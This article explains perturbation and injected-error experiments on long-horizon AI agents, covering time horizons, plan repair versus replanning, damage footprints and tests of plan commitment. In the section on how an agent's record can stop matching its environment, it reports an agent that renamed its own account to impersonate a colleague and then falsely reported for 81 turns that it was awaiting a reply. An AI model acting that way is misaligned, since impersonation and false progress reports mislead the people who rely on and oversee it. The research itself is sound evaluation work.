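# Mid-task perturbation and injected-error experiments on long-horizon AI agents

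## What is a mid-task perturbation experiment, and what is it for?

In a mid-task perturbation experiment, an experimenter lets an AI agent get partway through a long task, changes something, and records what the agent does next. The change, or perturbation, may be a new instruction from the user, different numbers in a file, or a mistake inserted into the record of what the agent has already done. Engineers have long run similar tests on conventional computer systems, called fault injection, to find out whether a system keeps working when part of it breaks. Experiments on AI agents share that purpose, but the agent's response is also evidence of whether it had a plan for the remaining steps before the change or was choosing each step well from the information it had at the time.

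### The parts of an agent's run

An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and reading the results. Software called the harness carries out the actions, stores notes, and assembles the context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context normally includes the instructions and a record of earlier steps. The model carries information about the task from one action to the next only through this text and the internal values it computes from it. If the harness cuts an early result from the context to save space, the agent can no longer use that result unless it saved the result to a file and opens that file again.

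Researchers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats the two as separate, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the harness as part of the agent. The distinction matters when something breaks, because a harness that automatically retries any failed tool call will get past a brief outage whatever the model does. An experimenter who looks only at the final result could then credit the model with the recovery. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and measuring how much each contributes is still an open problem.

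An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and the results it received. Wang and colleagues write it as a chain, x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on, where each x is the combined state of the agent and its environment, each a is an action, and each o is what the agent observed as a result. The agent reads the observations but sees only part of the underlying state. A perturbation experiment changes one element of this chain at a chosen point and lets the task continue from there. Because a language model's output varies from run to run even when nothing has changed, the experimenter needs many disturbed trajectories, along with undisturbed runs of the same task for comparison.

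### Three places to interfere

Suppose an agent has to send a manager a report on a product, combining sales figures with customer reviews. The job has twelve steps.

| Branch A: sales | Branch B: reviews | Joint steps |
|---|---|---|
| A1 fetch the sales data | B1 collect the reviews | C1 draft the report |
| A2 clean the data | B2 filter out the irrelevant ones | C2 send the report |
| A3 convert the currency | B3 translate them | |
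| A4 aggregate the figures | B4 classify them | |
| A5 draw a chart | B5 summarise them | |

Each step in a branch depends on the one before it, but the two branches don't depend on each other. The draft depends on both the chart and the summary. Suppose the agent has finished branch A and is about to translate the reviews (B3) when the experimenter intervenes.

One option is to change the goal. For example, the user tells the agent that the manager wants the figures in euros, not dollars. Nothing has broken, and the translation the agent was about to do is as useful as before. But A3, A4 and A5 are now out of date, so the agent has to revise work it had finished.

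The experimenter can instead keep the goal the same and change the environment, meaning the files, databases and services that the agent acts on. For example, they might replace the numbers in the cleaned sales file with last year's, or make the translation service stop responding. The agent will discover the service failure the next time it calls the service, but it will discover the file change only if it looks at the file again or notices that the figures make no sense.

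The third target is the agent's own record. The experimenter edits the context so that the agent appears to have used the wrong exchange rate at A3, or to have reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion a few steps earlier. An injected error is a mistake planted in the agent's earlier outputs, reasoning or tool results. Tool results can count as part of either the environment or the record, because when a service returns a false number, the fault is in the environment but the number stays in the context like any other entry.

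An agent's record can stop matching its environment without an experimenter's intervention, as in a case described by Wang and colleagues. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its record showed that it had asked Alex, but no such request existed in the environment. Resetting the record to an earlier point would not have fixed everything, because the account would have kept its new name.

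### What growing horizons leave open

Interest in these experiments comes largely from how quickly agents have improved at long tasks. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the research organisation METR publishes its measurements, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each agent on the tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve of success against human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent worked, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

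METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

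The growth in METR's time horizons looks solid, but any single horizon is a rough estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

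Neither the growth nor the level of an agent's horizon is enough to determine what the agent is doing better. The horizon can lengthen because the agent plans better and picks a shorter or safer route through the task, because it makes mistakes less often along the same route, or because it makes mistakes as often as before but recovers from more of them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that runs can get very long without any planning. It separates planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out, and it uses a task that needs only execution. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan,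 and the experimenters supply it.

The models differed widely even though the task required no planning. Nearly all of the Qwen and Gemma models that had to answer without written reasoning were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. In a second test, models could reason first and received all the words in a single turn. GPT-5 could then handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

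### The horizon formula

Sinha and colleagues also show with a little algebra how small differences in accuracy turn into large differences in length. They make two simplifying assumptions. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. And the agent never corrects itself, so that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. The horizon H is the number of steps at which that chance has dropped to the chosen success rate s, so pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and hence

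H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. For s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 7 steps, 0.99 gives about 69, and 0.999 about 693. On a test made of single steps, the move from 0.99 to 0.999 would look like a negligible gain. On long tasks it multiplies the horizon by ten.

Both assumptions are false of real agents. In the running-total task, a constant step accuracy of 0.99 would have carried a model to 69 turns, not 15. Accuracy falls during a run, partly because models err more often once their context contains their own earlier errors. Results on realistic tasks do not look like independent errors either. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the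 rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, all six results would match on about 3% of tasks, compared with the roughly two-thirds observed. The agent fails repeatedly on particular tasks, which could be due to a missing skill or a bad plan, and the formula has no term for either.

What the formula does well is show where recovery enters. Its second assumption is easy to relax, though the extension that follows is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Let the agent repair a share r of its errors, promptly and at no cost. A step now ends well in one of two ways: the agent gets it right at once, with probability p, or gets it wrong and repairs it, with probability (1 − p) × r. Replacing p by the sum of the two gives

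H = ln(s) / ln(p + (1 − p)r)

The table shows the result for an agent that makes an error once in a hundred steps (p = 0.99) and a success rate of 50%.

| Share of errors repaired (r) | Effective step accuracy | Horizon in steps | Success on the twelve-step report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 69 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 139 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 693 | 99% |

As long as errors are rare, repairing a share r of them multiplies the horizon by roughly 1/(1 − r). An agent that starts repairing 90% of its errors can therefore extend its horizon about tenfold, even if it makes errors as often as before and plans no better.

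### What injecting errors measures

Suppose one agent slips once in a thousand steps and never repairs anything, while another slips once in a hundred steps and repairs nine slips out of ten. Both have an effective step accuracy of 0.999 and a horizon of 693 steps, and their success rates are identical on undisturbed tasks of any length. If an experimenter puts one error into each run, the first agent fails every time and the second recovers in nine runs out of ten. The recovery rate is the share of disturbed runs in which the agent deals with the perturbation correctly. In the idealised model, it equals r.

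Waiting for agents to make their own mistakes and counting the repairs is slow. At p = 0.99, only about eleven of a hundred undisturbed runs of the twelve-step report would contain a mistake. Injecting an error into every run gives a hundred cases, and the experimenter knows exactly what went wrong and when.

Collections of failed runs can't replace perturbation experiments, because they exclude runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Wang and colleagues had instances of the AI model Claude read and annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents left it unused in 88% of these cases. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response corrected the faulty state. Because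 the sample contains only failures, its recovery rate is bound to be close to zero, so the study can't show how often agents recover. It does show that agents often had the means to notice their errors and did not use them.

Injecting errors has a limitation as a way of measuring r, because r varies with the kind of mistake, how visible it is, and how much work the agent has already built on it. A wrong exchange rate is easier to fix just before the agent starts A4 than after the report has gone out. Repairs also take steps, and the agent can make a new mistake at each one. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the one a run realises, and note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations. A recovery rate from one experiment is therefore best read as r for that type of error at that point in that task.

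A high recovery rate also doesn't show that the agent had a plan. An agent that picks each next action from the present situation, without representing later ones, can repair any error that is plainly visible in its context. How the agent responds to the error is more informative. Suppose the agent is translating reviews at B3 when it finds that the exchange rate at A3 was wrong. It might redo A3, A4 and A5, then resume the translation where it left off. It might discard everything and start over from A1. Or it might write a new list of steps for the whole remaining job and follow that. All three responses can end with a correct report in the manager's inbox, and all three would count as recoveries.

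## How do replanning and plan repair differ, and how is the difference measured?

Plan repair changes the damaged part of a plan and keeps the rest, while replanning produces a new plan for all the remaining work without trying to keep the old one. For example, an agent that finds a wrong exchange rate repairs its plan if it redoes only the conversion, the totals and the chart, but replans if it writes a new list of steps for the whole remaining job. An agent that starts again from the first step could be doing either, because it may follow the old steps again or new ones.

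Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions, have worked on the choice between replanning and plan repair since the early 1970s. Their programs stored plans explicitly, so they could compare a plan before and after a change. This comparison is much harder with a language model, which may never write its plan down.

### Getting back to the old plan

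One of the first machines to face the problem was a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A program called STRIPS planned its actions. STRIPS had a description of what must be true for each action to work and what the action changes, and it searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains what PLANEX did when the world didn't match the plan.

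For each point in the plan, PLANEX computed the minimum set of facts that had to hold for all the remaining steps to succeed, which Fikes called a kernel. Before every action, PLANEX checked the kernels from the end of the plan backwards. If the final kernel held, the task was finished. Otherwise PLANEX took the latest kernel that held and carried out the action after it. This rule let the robot skip a step whose result already existed and repeat a step that had failed. If no kernel held, PLANEX used STRIPS to plan new steps, with every kernel as a possible goal, so that a few new steps could lead back to some point in the old plan.

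Fikes traces how this should work when the robot has to push three boxes together and its map is wrong. The robot bumps into a box missing from the map, adds it and tries again. It then finds that two of the boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Next, the robot finds the door on its planned route shut. No kernel holds, so STRIPS finds a five-step detour through two other doors that ends just before the last step of the original plan. Fikes calls this replanning, but in the terms used above it is repair, because the detour is meant to make the rest of the old plan usable.

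An old plan could also save work on new problems. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson replaced the specific boxes and rooms in a finished plan with variables, so that STRIPS could later reuse all or part of the plan as a single large action.

According to Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing a plan takes, in the worst case, at least as much work as planning from scratch, and that changing the plan as little as possible can be strictly harder. Reuse may save nothing because a change in the world can leave none of the old plan usable. Keeping changes to a minimum can be harder because a program has to find a working plan and also establish that no other working plan is closer to the original.

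### Measuring how much of a plan survives

A worst-case result doesn't show what happens on typical problems. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared replanning with a program that adapts the existing plan. They found that repair produced plans closer to the original and could produce them faster. According to Tewari, in one set of delivery problems repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and colleagues also argued that similarity to the old plan, which they called plan stability, is valuable in itself because people and machines that work with an agent rely on its plans being predictable.

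Their measure of plan distance is the number of actions that appear in the old plan or the new one but not both. Suppose the translation service in the twelve-step report stops working at B3. An agent that switches to another service removes one action and adds one, a distance of 2. An agent that replaces all five review steps with three steps to obtain a ready-made review summary removes five actions and adds three, a distance of 8. The preservation rate is the share of the old plan's actions that remain unchanged. It is 11 out of 12 (92%) for the agent that switches services and 7 out of 12 (58%) for the agent that replaces the review steps.

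These figures depend on how edits are counted and whether finished steps are included. Some researchers count a replacement as one edit, which would halve the distance for the switch of service. At B3, five steps remain, so an agent that replaces one of them has preserved 92% of the whole plan but 80% of the remaining steps.

In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues point out that plan distance ignores the order of actions. If an agent moved C2 ahead of C1, it would be sending a report it had not written, but the plan distance would still be zero. They suggest also comparing causal links, each of which connects an action to a later action that needs its result.

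A program can try to repair a plan and still change more than it needs to, so a large distance between the old and new plans doesn't prove that it replanned. According to Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, no earlier planning system guaranteed a plan at the minimum distance from the old one.

### Similarity is not the same as keeping commitments

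A year before Fox and colleagues published, Cushing and Kambhampati (2005) argued in *Replanning: a New Perspective* that similarity to the original plan was the wrong goal. They said the usual reasons for keeping a plan are ultimately that other people may have made arrangements around it. Preserving the plan, in their view, is only "a crude heuristic" for keeping commitments to those people.

Cushing and Kambhampati give the example of a traveller, Romeo, who is going to a conference in Los Angeles when the conference hotel burns down. If Romeo has arranged to meet a friend there, keeping his travel plan lets him keep the appointment. If he hasn't, the trip is pointless. The plan distance is zero in both cases because the plan hasn't changed. Changing a plan can also help keep a commitment. In a variant where Romeo has forgotten his walking shoes, he may have to change his route through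 the city to reach the friend on time. Cushing and Kambhampati would therefore plan from scratch and add each commitment as a soft goal, which carries a reward but which the planner may give up if the reward doesn't justify the actions needed to meet it.

A system that replans can get stuck repeating a failed action. Suppose Romeo plans to drive somewhere, but his car won't start. His location and destination are the same as before, so a planner that updates only those two things will tell him to drive again. To escape the loop, the planner has to change its description of what driving does.

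Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested whether keeping a new plan similar to the old one also preserves the commitments that depend on the old one. They generated 48 problems in a simulated warehouse where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. The same planner revised its plans under three instructions: ignore the old plan, keep as many of its actions as possible, or keep as many commitments between the warehouse's machines as possible. Keeping the old actions produced the plans closest to the originals, but those plans generally broke the most commitments, because the situation had changed and some of the preserved actions no longer did what the other machines needed. Ignoring the old plan was orders of magnitude faster, but the planner never reused its earlier search, which a purpose-built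 repair program could do.

### How hierarchical repair climbs

A repair program must decide how much of a plan to reopen. Hierarchical planners can use the plan's structure to decide, because they build plans by splitting large tasks into smaller ones until only executable actions are left. The twelve-step report, for example, might split into preparing the sales figures, preparing the review summary, and writing and sending the report. Preparing the summary would split further into parts that include translating the reviews. The planner keeps the whole tree, so it can trace each action to the task it serves.

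When an action fails, the IPyHOPPER program goes to the task directly above it in the task tree and looks for another way to do that task from the current state. For a failed translation, it might try a different service. If every option fails, it moves up to the parent task, which in this example is preparing the review summary. There it might classify the reviews in their original languages and translate only the summary. After finding an alternative, it simulates the rest of the plan, and if a later action would now fail, it starts another repair there. The higher the program climbs, the more of the plan it replaces, so a repair near the top of the tree is close to full replanning.

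In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) compared IPyHOPPER with two other programs, SHOPFixer and Rewrite, on simulated satellites, planetary rovers and factory orders, with one disturbance per run. Like IPyHOPPER, SHOPFixer changes only a small part of the tree, but it records which actions depend on which and can detect a failure before it happens. The Rewrite program builds a new plan from the beginning that must start with exactly the actions already carried out.

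The programs differ in what they count as a repair, which affects the problems they can solve. In one satellite case, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer treated the preparation as failed and calibrated the instrument again. Rewrite reported that the problem was unsolvable, because the planning rules never allowed two calibrations without an observation in between. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired all of the satellite problems, while Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. Time limits also mattered, accounting for 78 of IPyHOPPER's 97 failures on the rover problems. A recovery rate therefore depends partly on what the experimenter accepts as a recovery and how long the agent is given to find one.

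### How far damage spreads

The footprint of a broken action is that action plus every later action that depends on it. If the currency conversion (A3) breaks, the footprint is the five actions A3, A4, A5, C1 and C2. The footprint would be seven actions if A1 broke and only one if C2 broke.

Tewari gives a formula for the average. Let n be the number of actions in the plan, and let R be the number of ordered pairs in which the second action depends on the first, directly or through others. If one action breaks at random, the expected footprint is

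1 + R/n

The expected footprint is 1 + R/n, where the 1 counts the broken action and R/n is the average number of actions that depend on it. R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on another. In the report, each of the two five-step branches contains 10 such pairs, for a total of 20. Both joint steps, C1 and C2, depend on all ten branch steps, which adds another 20, and C2 depends on C1, which adds 1. R is therefore 41, and with 12 actions the expected footprint is 1 + 41/12, or about 4.4 actions.

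A plan's expected footprint depends on how its actions are connected as well as how many there are. Twelve unconnected actions would have an expected footprint of 1, two separate chains of six would have 3.5, and a single chain of twelve would have (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5, the maximum for a plan of that size.

Plan distance measures how much the agent changes its plan in response to the damage, and it can differ widely from the footprint, which measures the damage itself. If the manager wants euros instead of dollars, the agent can replace one conversion step with another and rerun the same later steps. The footprint is then five actions, but the plan distance is only 2. Counting the repeated steps as changes would make this small repair look much larger.

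### When repair is worth it

Tewari uses the footprint in a formal model of when an agent should repair its plan, replan or give up. The paper includes no experiments with agents. Tewari, the sole author, is at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that they may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

The model starts from the damage depth d, which is the footprint as a share of the n actions in the plan. Each response has a payoff:

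Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n

Replan: V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n

Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that best plan. The effort of working out the revision is c_R(d) for repair and c_P for replanning. δ_R(d) and δ_P are the plan distances for repair and replanning, each divided by n. The stability price, σ, is the burden that each unit of plan distance places on whoever relies on the old plan, such as a supervisor who has to approve it again. W is the value of giving up, for example by handing the job to a person.

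As damage gets deeper, repair takes more effort and yields a worse plan, while the payoff of replanning stays the same. The two payoffs can therefore cross only once, at a threshold Tewari calls d*. The agent should repair below d* and replan above it, provided that replanning is worth at least as much as giving up (W). If it isn't, the agent should repair for as long as repair is worth more than W, and then abandon the task.

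In Tewari's illustrative settings for a 30-action plan, the choice between repair and replanning depends heavily on σ, the penalty per unit of distance from the original plan. With no penalty (σ = 0), replanning is better once damage exceeds about 32% of the plan (d*). This threshold rises to about 65% at σ = 0.25, and from about σ = 0.67 upwards repair is better at any level of damage. An agent facing damage to 42% of its plan, the share that the currency step affects in the report, should replan at σ = 0 and repair at the two higher values.

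The model also gives the price at which a worse plan becomes worth keeping:

σ* = (Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P) / (n × (δ_P − δ_R(d)))

The break-even weight on plan changes is repair's combined loss on quality and computation, relative to replanning, divided by how much less it changes the plan. With half the plan damaged, the same settings give a loss of about 2.4 and a reduction in distance of about 20 units, so repair is the better choice at any weight above roughly 0.12.

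Language models can write a new plan easily, which makes c_P small. If there is also no penalty for changing the plan, d* approaches zero as c_P does, and the best policy is to replan after every disturbance. Frequent replanning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is unable to stick to a plan.

Tewari extends the model to repeated disturbances. If every revision carries a fixed penalty, it is best to tolerate small problems, so the agent keeps following a plan it would not choose if it were starting now. Each repair may also leave the plan harder to work with, which Tewari calls patch debt, and if the debt grows large enough the agent should rebuild. Tewari also finds that measuring the damage helps only when the depth could be on either side of the threshold.

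The mathematics looks sound. Tewari proves the main results and reports no violations in 1.6 million numerical evaluations of the basic model. But the proofs and evaluations show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and several of those assumptions fit AI agents poorly.

The model counts everything in the footprint as damaged. If a second translation service gives equivalent output, the steps after B3 need no revision, and Tewari accepts that the footprint is then an overestimate. The model also counts only actions still to come. When the agent is at B3, the conversion at A3 is already finished, so a fault there would not appear in d unless the experimenter put the affected steps back into the plan. The average of 1 + R/n also assumes that every action is equally likely to break, but a step that calls an outside service is probably more likely to break than one that adds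 numbers.

Tewari notes that a language model may use about the same amount of text for a small repair as for a large one, so the assumption that repair takes steadily more effort as damage increases is also doubtful. In that case, repair and replanning may be equally good over a range of depths, with no sharp threshold.

### What known methods of revision look like

An agent that changes three parts of its plan after a disturbance may have repaired the plan or made a new one. Measures of plan change are easier to interpret when we know what results each method produces. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides these reference results for travel itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable.

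The comparison covered three systems. In the replanning system, a language model reads the traveller's request and a constraint solver builds a complete new itinerary, without trying to match the old one. The hierarchical system is IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model. In the local editing system, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves the rest unchanged.

Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a solution. The other 125 had none, so the right response was to refuse. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once. Yuan and colleagues divided each itinerary into slots, such as the hotel in a given city, and counted changes only in successful revisions. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model.

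| Method | Disruptions | Success | Mean edits | Slots preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Single | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | Single | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | Single | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Full replanning | Compound | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | Compound | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | Compound | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

The preservation rates after a single disruption were similar with the other two language models, at about 65% for replanning and 92% for local editing. Replanning also made more edits in cases that both methods solved, so the gap is not due to the methods succeeding on different cases. On the 346 single disruptions that both replanning and hierarchical repair solved, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and hierarchical repair 1.0. On the 167 compound cases that both solved, the averages were 9.1 and 2.2.

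After a single disruption, replanning succeeded in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484, but replanning made more than six times as many changes, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

Tewari reads the compound cases as support for the threshold model, since replanning did better when the damage was deeper. The evidence is weak. Replanning led by eight cases out of 200, and IPyHOPPER ran out of time on twelve, so a longer time limit might have closed the gap. With either of the other two language models, replanning did worse than hierarchical repair. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the groups of compound cases used different itineraries that weren't matched for difficulty, so the results can't show the effect of adding a disruption.

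Their token counts go against the model's assumption that small repairs take little computation. Local editing with Gemini used an average of 23,469 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per single disruption, about 17 times as many as replanning, even though it usually changed one item. Much of the replanning happened in the solver, which uses no tokens, so this comparison is specific to these systems. It still shows that finding a small change to a plan can take a lot of computation.

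The 65% that survived full replanning may be the most useful figure for judging other agents. The replanning system did not try to keep any of the old plan, but the traveller's dates, budget and destinations ruled out many alternatives. A preservation rate of 65% in this task would therefore not be evidence of repair, and other tasks will have different baselines. An experimenter can estimate the baseline by having an agent plan the disturbed task without seeing the old plan, then measuring how much of the old plan reappears.

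The calibration applies only partly to language-model agents. Yuan and colleagues disrupted accepted itineraries before the trip began, so the disruption could not invalidate any finished work. Their replanning system also made no use of the old itinerary. A language-model agent usually has its earlier plan in its context, and may copy most of it while writing a complete new one. The plan distance would then be small, and the new plan would look just like a repair.

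## Which responses would show that an agent was holding a plan?

A response to a perturbation is evidence of a plan only if an agent without a plan would probably have responded differently. Here, a plan means a maintained plan, which is a representation of several future steps that lasts from one step to the next and influences which steps the agent takes. Agents can perform well without one, so it helps to predict how those agents would behave.

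### Four agents and one report

A stepwise policy chooses each action from the present situation and represents no later steps. It can still switch to another service after an error message shows that one is down, because switching is usually the right response to that error.

A recomputing planner makes a complete plan before every action, carries out the first step and discards the rest. It looks as far ahead as any planner, but its previous plan doesn't influence its next one.

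An agent with a written plan keeps a list of steps in its context or in a file and consults it while working, but it may not follow the list. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) investigates whether agents carry out the approach they declare or fall back to reacting one step at a time. Success at the task doesn't show whether an agent followed its plan, because an agent may also succeed by an inefficient route, from memory or by chance.

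An agent with a maintained internal plan represents future steps only in the values that its network computes, not in a written list.

The table gives predictions for the twelve-step report, in which steps A1 to A5 prepare the sales figures, B1 to B5 prepare a summary of customer reviews, and C1 and C2 draft and send the report. Normally the agent translates the reviews into English at B3 and classifies them at B4. The third row covers the case where classifying them first would work just as well.

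| Perturbation | Stepwise policy | Recomputing planner | Written plan | Maintained internal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A2, the user says the report must be in French | Translates the reviews into English at B3 and finds the problem at C1 | Translates them into French at B3 | Translates them into French if it has updated its list | Translates them into French at B3 |
| At B3, the agent learns that A3 used the wrong exchange rate | Corrects the error it can see, and may overlook the chart | Redoes A3 to A5, and may also change the remaining review steps | Redoes A3 to A5, then continues down its list | Redoes A3 to A5, then continues as before |
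| An outage wipes out unfinished review work, leaving two equally good orders | Takes whichever order looks natural now | Chooses again, whichever order it had begun | Follows the order on its list | Goes back to the order it had begun |
| At B3, the user asks an unrelated question | Resumes if the unfinished translation is easy to see | Resumes the old sequence if it is still the best one | Rereads its list and resumes | Resumes the old sequence |

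All four agents could deliver a correct report after each of these perturbations, even if the stepwise policy has to translate the reviews twice in the first row, so a recovery rate can't distinguish them.

An agent that holds a plan may repair it or replan, as Tewari's threshold model implies. A stepwise policy can imitate both responses, by fixing only the error in front of it or by starting again when its context becomes confusing. So whether an agent repaired or replanned doesn't show whether it held a plan. Which steps changed, when they changed, and whether the agent's earlier plan made any difference are more informative.

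### Anticipation

In the French example, the user's message arrives while the agent is cleaning sales data. The requirement applies to the draft, which is at least eight steps away, so the agent could continue for some time without violating it. An agent that looks ahead will see that the review summary goes into the draft, so the reviews should be in French, and will change B3 before writing the draft. A stepwise policy has no representation of the draft at B3, so it has no reason to change the usual translation.

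Anticipation is evidence against a stepwise policy, but a recomputing planner also anticipates, even if it carries nothing over from one plan to the next. Each new plan extends to the end of the task, so the French requirement affects B3 in every plan made after the message arrives.

A stepwise policy might also pass this test. By the time the agent reaches B3, its context contains both the word "French" and a translation task, and the policy might connect them without considering the draft. An experimenter could check for this by telling other agents that only the email accompanying the report must be in French. An agent that looks ahead would still translate the reviews into English, while one reacting to the word would probably switch to French.

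### Selective revision

Selective revision means changing only the faulty step and the steps that depend on it. When the agent learns at B3 that the exchange rate was wrong, it should redo the conversion, the totals and the chart, then resume the translation.

This result would be evidence that the agent doesn't just start again after any problem or correct only the number it was told about. When the agent redoes the chart also matters. An agent that represents the dependencies can redo it straight away, whereas an agent following a stepwise policy might fix the exchange rate, return to the reviews, and redo the chart only when it starts the draft and notices that the figures disagree.

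But a recomputing planner can produce the same pattern, because the task often leaves few sensible alternatives. If the reviews still need translating, classifying and summarising, a plan made from scratch will probably include those steps. As with the travel itineraries, selective revision is evidence that the old plan influenced the agent only when the agent keeps more of that plan than a fresh planner would reproduce.

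### Return after an interruption

Suppose the user interrupts the translation to ask how many products the company sells. The agent looks up the answer, replies, and goes back to translating. Going back shows that the agent's next action doesn't depend mainly on the latest message. An agent that worked that way would be of little use on long tasks.

Returning to the old sequence rules out little else. The folder of half-translated reviews is still there, so a stepwise policy can select the next step from it, and a planner that recomputes will arrive at the old sequence again because it is still the best way to finish. The robot program PLANEX returned to its old plan because it had the plan in memory, but the same behaviour in a language model could have a different cause. Returning tests commitment only when the agent could continue equally well in another way.

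### Commitment

The commitment test needs two routes that are equally good from the agent's current position, and a separate group of agents that has started each one. In the example, some agents start by translating the reviews and others by classifying them. An outage then clears the unfinished work from both services, so the files are the same in every run and the agents can again do the two steps in either order.

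A recomputing planner should fail this test. Its new plan depends on the present state of the task, which is the same for both groups, so the order it had begun should make no difference. An agent with a maintained plan should tend to go back to its own order. The size of the tendency is easy to express. If X is the order that starts with translation and Y the order that starts with classification, then

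commitment effect = P(X after starting X) − P(X after starting Y)

where P is the share of agents that choose X after the outage. Suppose that agents with no history choose X 70% of the time. A recomputing planner would choose it 70% of the time in both groups, giving an effect of zero. Agents that always went back to their own order would score 100% and 0%, for an effect of 1. Both groups are necessary. A planner that breaks every tie by choosing X would look perfectly committed if the experimenter tested it only after it had started on X.

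The experimenter should assign the starting order at random, because an agent that chooses its own order may choose the same one again for the same reason. Telling the agent which order to use is no better, because it may return to that order only because it was told to use it. One solution is to make only one of the two services available at the start, and both after the outage.

An agent may prefer one of two routes that the experimenter considers equal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grid mazes to a goal. Some mazes had two equally short paths, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Experimenters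 can avoid mistaking such a preference for commitment by making a comparison with agents that have no history, or with both starting groups.

The agent may also have good reasons to stay on its route that are unrelated to an earlier plan. Others may have made arrangements around the route, and Talamadupula and colleagues also treat anything the agent has already spent to make part of its plan possible as a commitment. If the agent has bought a month's access to the translation service or told a colleague to expect translated reviews at noon, the routes are no longer equally good, and a recomputing planner that takes these facts into account would also stay.

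Even a clear result can have more than one explanation. An agent with a written plan can pass by reading it, so the experimenter has to remove or alter the plan to find out whether the agent was relying on anything else. A language model may also repeat an order of steps only because its context contains many examples of it, so experiments need separate controls for that.

### Why an agent might keep a plan it wouldn't choose now

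The commitment test relies on a view of intention that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to settle some matters in advance. The other is that people have to coordinate with one another and with their own future actions.

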